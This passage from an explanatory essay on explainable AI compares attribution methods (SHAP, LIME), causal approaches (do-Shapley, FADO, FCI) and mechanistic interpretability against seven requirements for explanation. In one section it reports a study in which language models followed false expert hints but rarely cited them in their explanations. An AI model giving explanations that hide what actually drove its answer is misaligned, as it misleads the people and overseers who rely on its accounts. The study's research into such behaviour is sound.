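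- Sophia Wagner and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours with microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair that affects which treatments work. The heat maps highlighted mucus-rich regions, as doctors would expect from the known mechanism. Here the explanation did concern the disease, but it came from earlier research, and the maps led to no new prediction that could test it.
- Christian Feldmann and colleagues trained models to recognise compounds that act on two biological targets instead of one. Shapley values repeatedly highlighted a caffeine structure within some of the compounds. This suggested a new hypothesis, that the caffeine structure causes such compounds to act on both targets. The researchers searched the literature and found an earlier study of different caffeine-based molecules that acted on the same two targets.

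Boge and Mosig go too far when they write that, after this search, a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. The earlier study makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of one dataset, but it doesn't show that similar molecules without caffeine would fail to act on both targets. A few compounds in Feldmann's data contained the caffeine structure but were listed as acting on only one target, and the models misclassified nearly all of them. The structure alone is therefore probably not enough to make a compound act on both targets, unless these compounds do act on both and nobody had discovered it yet.

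Boge and Mosig suggest how chemists could run the missing tests. They could alter the caffeine structure in a molecule and see whether the molecule still acts on both targets, or compare varied groups of molecules with and without the structure. These tests would address Woodward's question of what happens under intervention. A mechanistic explanation would also need to show how the structure binds to each target.

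The defence is still stronger than Oh's, which gave no measurable criterion for an acceptable explanation. Boge and Mosig ask for a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Support for the hypothesis then comes from new evidence, so even an inaccurate attribution can be useful if it leads to a hypothesis that survives the test.

### Learning about the data from a model

Timo Freiesleben and colleagues take a more statistical approach. They accept that individual parts of a complex model may not correspond to anything in the world, but argue that researchers can still learn from the model as a whole. They recommend that researchers state their question about the data precisely, work out how an ideal predictor would answer it, then estimate that answer with the trained model and report the uncertainty.

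Suppose a researcher wants to know the average outcome among patients with a given blood pressure. The ideal predictor for squared error is f(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Averaging its predictions over real patients with that blood pressure gives

E[ f(X) | Xⱼ = xⱼ ] = E[ Y | Xⱼ = xⱼ ]

This is the quantity conditional SHAP uses when only feature j is known. Here it is the answer to one definite question about the data, whereas the final SHAP score averages it with the answers to many others. It also avoids the mistake with suppressor variables. In the example where age was unrelated to a disease but helped a model interpret blood pressure, the average risk would be the same at every age.

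The researcher can estimate the uncertainty by retraining the model on different samples. Boge and Mosig seek support from further experiments, while Freiesleben and colleagues derive it from the relation between an accurate model and the data distribution. Freiesleben and colleagues' method can therefore establish associations without a new experiment, but it needs causal assumptions to support causal conclusions.

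### Credit decisions and the law

A lender who refuses a loan usually has to answer a question about the model or procedure that made the decision, not about what causes people to default. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation requires these reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, but does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

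The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. They can pick the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. These methods resemble SHAP with two different baselines, and the choice between them can change the reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 20 for credit history, while all applicants average 45 and 30, and those who only just passed average 38 and 32. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls short by 15 points on income and 10 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who only just passed, the shortfalls are 8 and 12, so the main reason is credit history.

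European law requires something closer to Woodward's condition. Afroogh and colleagues write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation established a "right to explanation". Lawyers long disputed this, because the binding text provides only for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the right exists, in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

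For many models, there is no reliable way to work out from SHAP scores how a particular change to the input data would affect the prediction. A company can find out by making that change and running the model again.

Neither kind of answer settles whether a system treats groups fairly. Cickovic and Serafino mention the Apple Card, which in 2019 appeared to give women lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. Gender was not an input to the model, so a standard SHAP chart would give it no score. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. To judge whether a lender discriminates, an investigator has to compare how it treats men and women with similar finances, and a chart for one applicant doesn't show that.

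## Whether causal and mechanistic methods meet the requirements

Critics of attribution usually recommend replacing it with causal methods, which estimate what would happen in the world if someone changed a feature, or with mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal parts. Both have to meet the same seven requirements as LIME and SHAP.

### Shapley values with a causal model

In 2020 Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values. These keep Shapley's rule for dividing the total but require a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The value of a set of features S is

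v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Because the features in S really change, their effects on the other features count too. In Janzing and colleagues' example, two features are always equal, the model is f = x₁, and both features are 1. The causal Shapley values then depend on why the features are equal:

| Why the features are equal | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
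| x₂ causes x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1/2 | 0 |

The model and the data are the same in all three rows, so conditional SHAP and interventional SHAP each give the same scores in every row. Causal Shapley values give x₂ credit only if changing it would change the prediction, but the analyst has to know in advance which row is true.

These scores still concern the prediction. If a model predicts flu from sneezing, making someone sneeze raises the predicted probability of flu, so sneezing gets a positive score. A related method, do-Shapley, uses the real outcome Y instead of the model's output:

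v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Making someone sneeze doesn't give them flu, so sneezing now scores zero under do-Shapley. With a correct causal model, do-Shapley gets the direction of causation right for questions about the world, which SHAP cannot do. It still averages over combinations of features, so a real cause can score zero if its effects cancel across those combinations, as one eligibility criterion did in the invented lung-cancer example.

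### Karimi's case for the true causal model

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that explainable AI is "causality in disguise" and that its methods disagree because researchers have not tried to find the true causal model. Karimi reduces the field to six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would have differed for another input.

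A structural causal model has four components:

M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩

V contains the variables to be explained, and U contains the outside influences on them. F contains an equation for each variable in V, and P(U) is the probability distribution of U.

Karimi's first theorem is that the true model is enough to answer all six questions if there are no causal loops or unmeasured common causes. The hardest questions are counterfactual, and answering them takes three steps. Suppose the true equation is Y = 2X + U, and one person has X = 1 and Y = 5. We first work out that U = 3 for this person, then set X to 0, and finally calculate that Y would have been 3.

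The second theorem states that the true model is also necessary. Any model with a wrong equation or a wrong distribution P(U) gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions.

Both results follow almost directly from how Karimi sets up the problem. An answer counts as accurate and complete only if it matches the true model, and Karimi assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one question. Karimi replies that the theorems are still useful because they give researchers a target. Statisticians likewise use the best possible classifier as a standard, even though nobody has it.

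That is a reasonable defence of the target, but the theorem doesn't show that every explanation needs the whole causal model. Someone who only wants to know what a model would output for a changed input can run the model on that input. A correct causal model also doesn't always describe a mechanism. For instance, it can answer questions about how a lamp is wired only if its variables include the wires.

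The larger problem is that people rarely know the true model. Karimi acknowledges this, and adds that observational data often cannot settle which model is true. Compare two models in which U and the cause are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1:

Model A: Y = 0.6X + 0.8U

Model B: X = 0.6Y + 0.8U

Models A and B produce the same data, in which X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.6 in model A but has no effect on Y in model B. An experiment on X would show which model is right, but more data of the same kind would not.

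Hidden common causes make the problem worse, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Karimi therefore recommends approximate causal models that users help to correct. Karimi also accepts that feature scores may be enough to find patterns, biases or anomalies when nobody plans to intervene.

### Learning causal effects from simulated data

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate causal effects from a table of observational data without a causal graph. Their method rescales every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each feature i, it then estimates

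τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ_Y

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. This is the average change in the outcome if someone moved the feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

The researchers trained FADO on simulations, repeating three steps:

1. They drew random structural causal models from 11 families, some with curved effects and some with hidden common causes.
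2. They generated a table of data from each model and calculated every feature's true effect, which they could do because they had the equations.
3. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict those effects from the table alone.

After 150,000 training steps, FADO could estimate all the effects in a new dataset at once. The researchers first tested it on five small causal patterns, each with 50 random sets of coefficients. The table gives the averages. SHAP measures a different quantity, so its scores can be compared with the true effects only in whether they are close to zero.

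| Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Linked to the outcome only by a measured common cause | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| First cause in a chain | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Second cause in the same chain | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Joint effect of the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

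FADO correctly gave zero to features like sneezing, which the outcome causes. It also detected the first cause in the chain, which SHAP almost missed because the model could get the same information from the second cause. But FADO's estimates of the real effects were much too small.

On 500 new simulated causal models in each of eight settings, FADO's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. LiNGAM, an older method, did as well as FADO or better in the linear settings that met its assumptions. The tests favour FADO because the new causal models came from the same families as its training data. They are also unfair to SHAP, which is meant to describe a model and does not try to estimate τ.

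Flaxman and colleagues also gave the two Shapley methods the true causal model. Do-Shapley had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 and beat FADO when there were hidden common causes. Causal Shapley values had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.77, probably because they explain predictions instead of outcomes.

FADO did much worse on real data from a marketing experiment, in which a company randomly sent an e-mail to some of 42,613 customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column that copied the outcome with some noise. Changing this column could not make anyone visit the website, but SHAP ranked it first and FADO gave it an effect of 1.03. The e-mail's true effect was 0.22, but FADO estimated it at −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.09.

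In another test, FADO was used to analyze measurements from a box of lights and sensors whose true effects were known from experiments. It assigned an effect of 0.92 to an infrared sensor whose true effect was zero, and only 0.66 to the blue light, whose true effect was 1.70. The paper's text and table give conflicting results for SHAP on this test.

A more encouraging result comes from 124 randomised trials, where FADO's estimates for the treatments had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results. But this doesn't show that FADO can deal with confounding, because randomisation removes it. Comparing the two groups' average outcomes in the same tables would also give the right answer.

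More training cannot solve the whole problem. Flaxman and colleagues prove that, even with ideal training, FADO's estimate is the average over all the causal models that fit the data, weighted by their plausibility in the simulations. The true τ is 1.2 in model A and 0 in model B, so if the two were equally plausible, FADO would estimate 0.6, which is wrong for both.

FADO's estimates vary more between resampled versions of a table when they are less accurate, so this variation can indicate uncertainty. But its error margins are too narrow. In linear simulations where the data could not determine the effects, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 39% of the time.

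### Causal discovery applied to a model's predictions

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) use causal discovery to look for causes of a model's predictions among features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing, instead of pixels.

Their method takes a trained image classifier and a set of images that people have labelled with such features. An algorithm called FCI tests which features and predictions remain associated when others are held fixed, and draws a graph from the results. The analyst specifies only that a prediction cannot cause anything in the image. An arrow from a feature to the prediction marks a cause, and a two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. Sometimes the results don't distinguish the two, and the algorithm leaves the end of the arrow open.

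The researchers first simulated 5,000 images in which vertical bars and circles affected the outcome. Rectangles had no effect but appeared more often alongside circles. When the researchers left circles off the list of features, FCI still identified vertical bars as a possible cause and correctly attributed the association between rectangles and the outcome to something missing from the list.

They then applied the method to a bird classifier that was right 87% of the time. Across 50 resampled datasets, wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes of its predictions. LIME and SHAP highlighted parts of the birds but could not separate wing shape from wing pattern, because both are in the same place. The causal method has the advantage of separating them, and its graph covers a whole collection of images instead of one. But nobody knew which features the classifier used, so the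 experiment can't confirm that the graph was right.

FCI also assumes that if two variables show no association, neither causes the other. Suppressor variables break this assumption. In the earlier example, a model uses age to correct a blood pressure reading, and its predictions show no association with age. FCI would remove the link between age and the predictions, even though entering a different age would change the prediction. Sani and colleagues accept that simulating interventions directly may be more informative where possible.

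### Interventions inside a network

Researchers don't have to infer a network's internal causal structure from observational data, but they still need an account of its calculation that is both correct and short enough to understand.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for such accounts by changing a network's activations, the values its internal units take. In activation patching, they record a unit's activation on one input. They then run the network on a second input, replace that unit's activation with the recorded one, and let the calculation continue.

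Suppose a network adds three numbers, and two hypotheses describe how it does so:

Hypothesis 1: (x₁ + x₂) + x₃

Hypothesis 2: x₁ + (x₂ + x₃)

Both give the right answer for every input. With a baseline of zeros, SHAP gives the same scores in both cases, namely the three numbers themselves. To find out which is true, a researcher can look for a unit h that might hold the sum in brackets:

1. The network receives (4, 5, 7), and the researcher records h.
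2. The network receives (1, 2, 3). Its normal output is 6.
3. The researcher runs (1, 2, 3) again but sets h to the recorded value.

Under hypothesis 1, h is now 4 + 5 = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Under hypothesis 2, h is 5 + 7 = 12, and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. If the network outputs 12, hypothesis 2 is wrong about h. If the output also matches hypothesis 1 for many other pairs of inputs, the researcher has good evidence that h holds the sum of the first two numbers.

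This is a small case of causal abstraction. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a simple causal model as an abstraction of a network if each variable in the model corresponds to a group of units in the network, and intervening on the variable corresponds to intervening on the group. The parts of a network that together perform a task are called a circuit.

Kevin Wang's team found a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The circuit behind this prediction consists of attention heads, which move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to reduce attention to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

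*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) compares this kind of work with biology and divides it into three steps. Decomposition splits a task into smaller operations, such as two additions. Localisation finds the parts that perform them, such as h. Recomposition, which is optional, puts the parts back together in a working model. Rabiza notes that a single neuron often has no clear role, so researchers usually have to look for larger patterns. Saliency maps and relevance propagation can help find these patterns but may not give a complete mechanistic explanation.

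### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. Both hypotheses about the sum are behaviourally faithful, but only one can be explanatorily faithful.

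They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it explains the network itself, not a larger system that also includes, for example, web search or a rule for choosing the next word.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network. An explanation that says the aether pushed a pen off a desk fails this condition, even though it describes a causal chain.
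- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assess LIME or SHAP by name, but their definition excludes both. The two methods score inputs and leave out everything between the input and the output, so their scores are not causal-mechanistic. LIME's surrogate also fails the ontic condition if its weights correspond to nothing inside the network. The methods can more easily meet the other two conditions, because the scores can describe the network itself and an analyst can test a surrogate on new variants of the input.

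LIME and interventional SHAP measure what happens when an analyst changes the inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi understate this when they describe post-hoc methods in general as producing explanations that seem to correlate with a model's behaviour. They do make clear that an explanation can be useful without being mechanistic.

The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a good mechanistic explanation. An account can be short enough to be useful only if people can understand the concepts the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism and leave it as a conjecture. Explaining the model also may not explain a system in which several models interact.

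### Rival circuits and unstable features

Two teams, led by Bilal Chughtai and Dashiell Stander, studied the same small network, which had learned a task from algebra. Each proposed a mechanism that seemed valid, but the two contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue that the field needs better criteria for choosing between explanations.

The addition example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose the first and third numbers are equal in every test. If the researcher takes h from a run on (4, 5, 4) and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 1), both hypotheses predict an output of 10. Any number of tests like this would support both hypotheses, so the researcher needs inputs where the first and third numbers differ to tell them apart.

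This weakens an argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the philosophy of science. They hold that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, it would take a miracle for it not to be at least roughly true. But an explanation can also succeed because the tests are too similar to one another.

The parts themselves may be unreliable. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers in this field call these items features, though they are internal patterns and not input variables. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe three common problems with such patterns:

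- Changing one pattern may affect several behaviours.
- The same change may have different effects on similar inputs.
- Several different patterns may seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

In one case, researchers studied a model's activations on chat conversations and found a pattern for refusing requests. The pattern did not carry over to ordinary web text. If the role of a part of the model changes with the kind of text, an explanation based on that part has limited scope.

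Some interventions work. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who used sparse autoencoders for computer code to strengthen a model's patterns related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The model then performed better on problems that needed regular expressions. Lee and colleagues want claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they think many current claims don't meet that standard.

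### Controls that could prove a mechanism wrong

An intervention can have a large effect without supporting the claim researchers draw from it. Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied this in *What Would Falsify It?* by having language models answer multiple-choice questions and explain their answers. Each question came with a false hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Three of the four models tested mentioned the hint as a reason in at most 1.8% of their explanations.

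The question was whether the hint still affected the calculation that produced the explanation, even when the text didn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh considered three kinds of evidence and matched each with a control:

| Evidence that seems to support the claim | Control that could undermine it |
|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Other components that are generally as important account for as much |
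| Activations copied from the answer change the explanation | Activations from a run with a different hint change it by the same amount |
| A pattern in the activations reveals which option the hint named | A pattern fitted to scrambled labels has an equal effect when altered |

All three kinds of evidence looked favourable in the first three models, but none was sufficient once Eftekharizadeh applied the controls. In the strongest case, a pattern predicted the hint very accurately (R² = 0.95), and altering it had a larger effect than altering a random pattern with similar geometry. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the hint named, and the usual random control would not have revealed this.

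A fourth model passed the test on one measure, although the changes to its activations were not equal in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish the mechanism. The hint might still affect the explanation through untested parts.

A stricter approach, called compact proofs, uses a proposed mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof and a guarantee closer to the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this approach promising, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

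### Causal methods and circuits against the seven requirements

The table judges do-Shapley and FADO on questions about the world, and circuits on questions about the model.

| Requirement | Do-Shapley with the true causal model | FADO | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevance | Met under conditions: a feature's effects do not cancel | Met under conditions: the data determine the effects | Met under conditions: controls rule out effects unrelated to the claim |
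| 2. Direction from cause to effect | Met: the causal model supplies it | Met under conditions: the data determine the direction | Met: the calculation runs from input to output |
| 3. Answers about interventions | Met under conditions: an average over combinations is enough | Met under conditions: the reader needs to know whether a feature matters, not how much | Met under conditions: the tests cover the change in question |
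| 4. Parts and their organisation | Not met by the scores | Not met | Met under conditions: the parts keep their roles |
| 5. Scope beyond the single case | Not met by the scores, though the causal model has wider scope | Met under conditions: new cases resemble those in the data | Met under conditions: the circuit also works on new inputs |
| 6. Truth, or a justified idealisation | Met by assumption | Met under conditions: the real process resembles the simulations | Met under conditions: tests rule out rival circuits |
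| 7. Testability | Met under conditions: someone can run the experiment | Met under conditions: someone can run the experiment | Met under conditions: the tests include suitable controls |

For questions about the world, causal methods can meet the first three requirements by adding causal assumptions. LIME and SHAP cannot meet them without further causal evidence. An analyst who uses do-Shapley states the assumptions in a causal graph, while FADO takes them from its simulations, where a user may not notice them. Neither method describes the mechanism that connects a cause to its effect.

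Circuits can meet the fourth requirement, which LIME and SHAP fail. They can also have wider scope than a SHAP score, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers have few general laws about which circuits will appear in a network. Most studies treat each circuit separately, even when the circuits for two tasks share parts.

Understanding a model's mechanism also doesn't reveal the mechanism in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that researchers can learn about proteins, for instance, by studying a network that predicts them well, since its success suggests that its internal structure corresponds to something real. But the correspondence may be only a correlation. A researcher could understand every step of a storm forecast based on a barometer and still not learn what causes storms.
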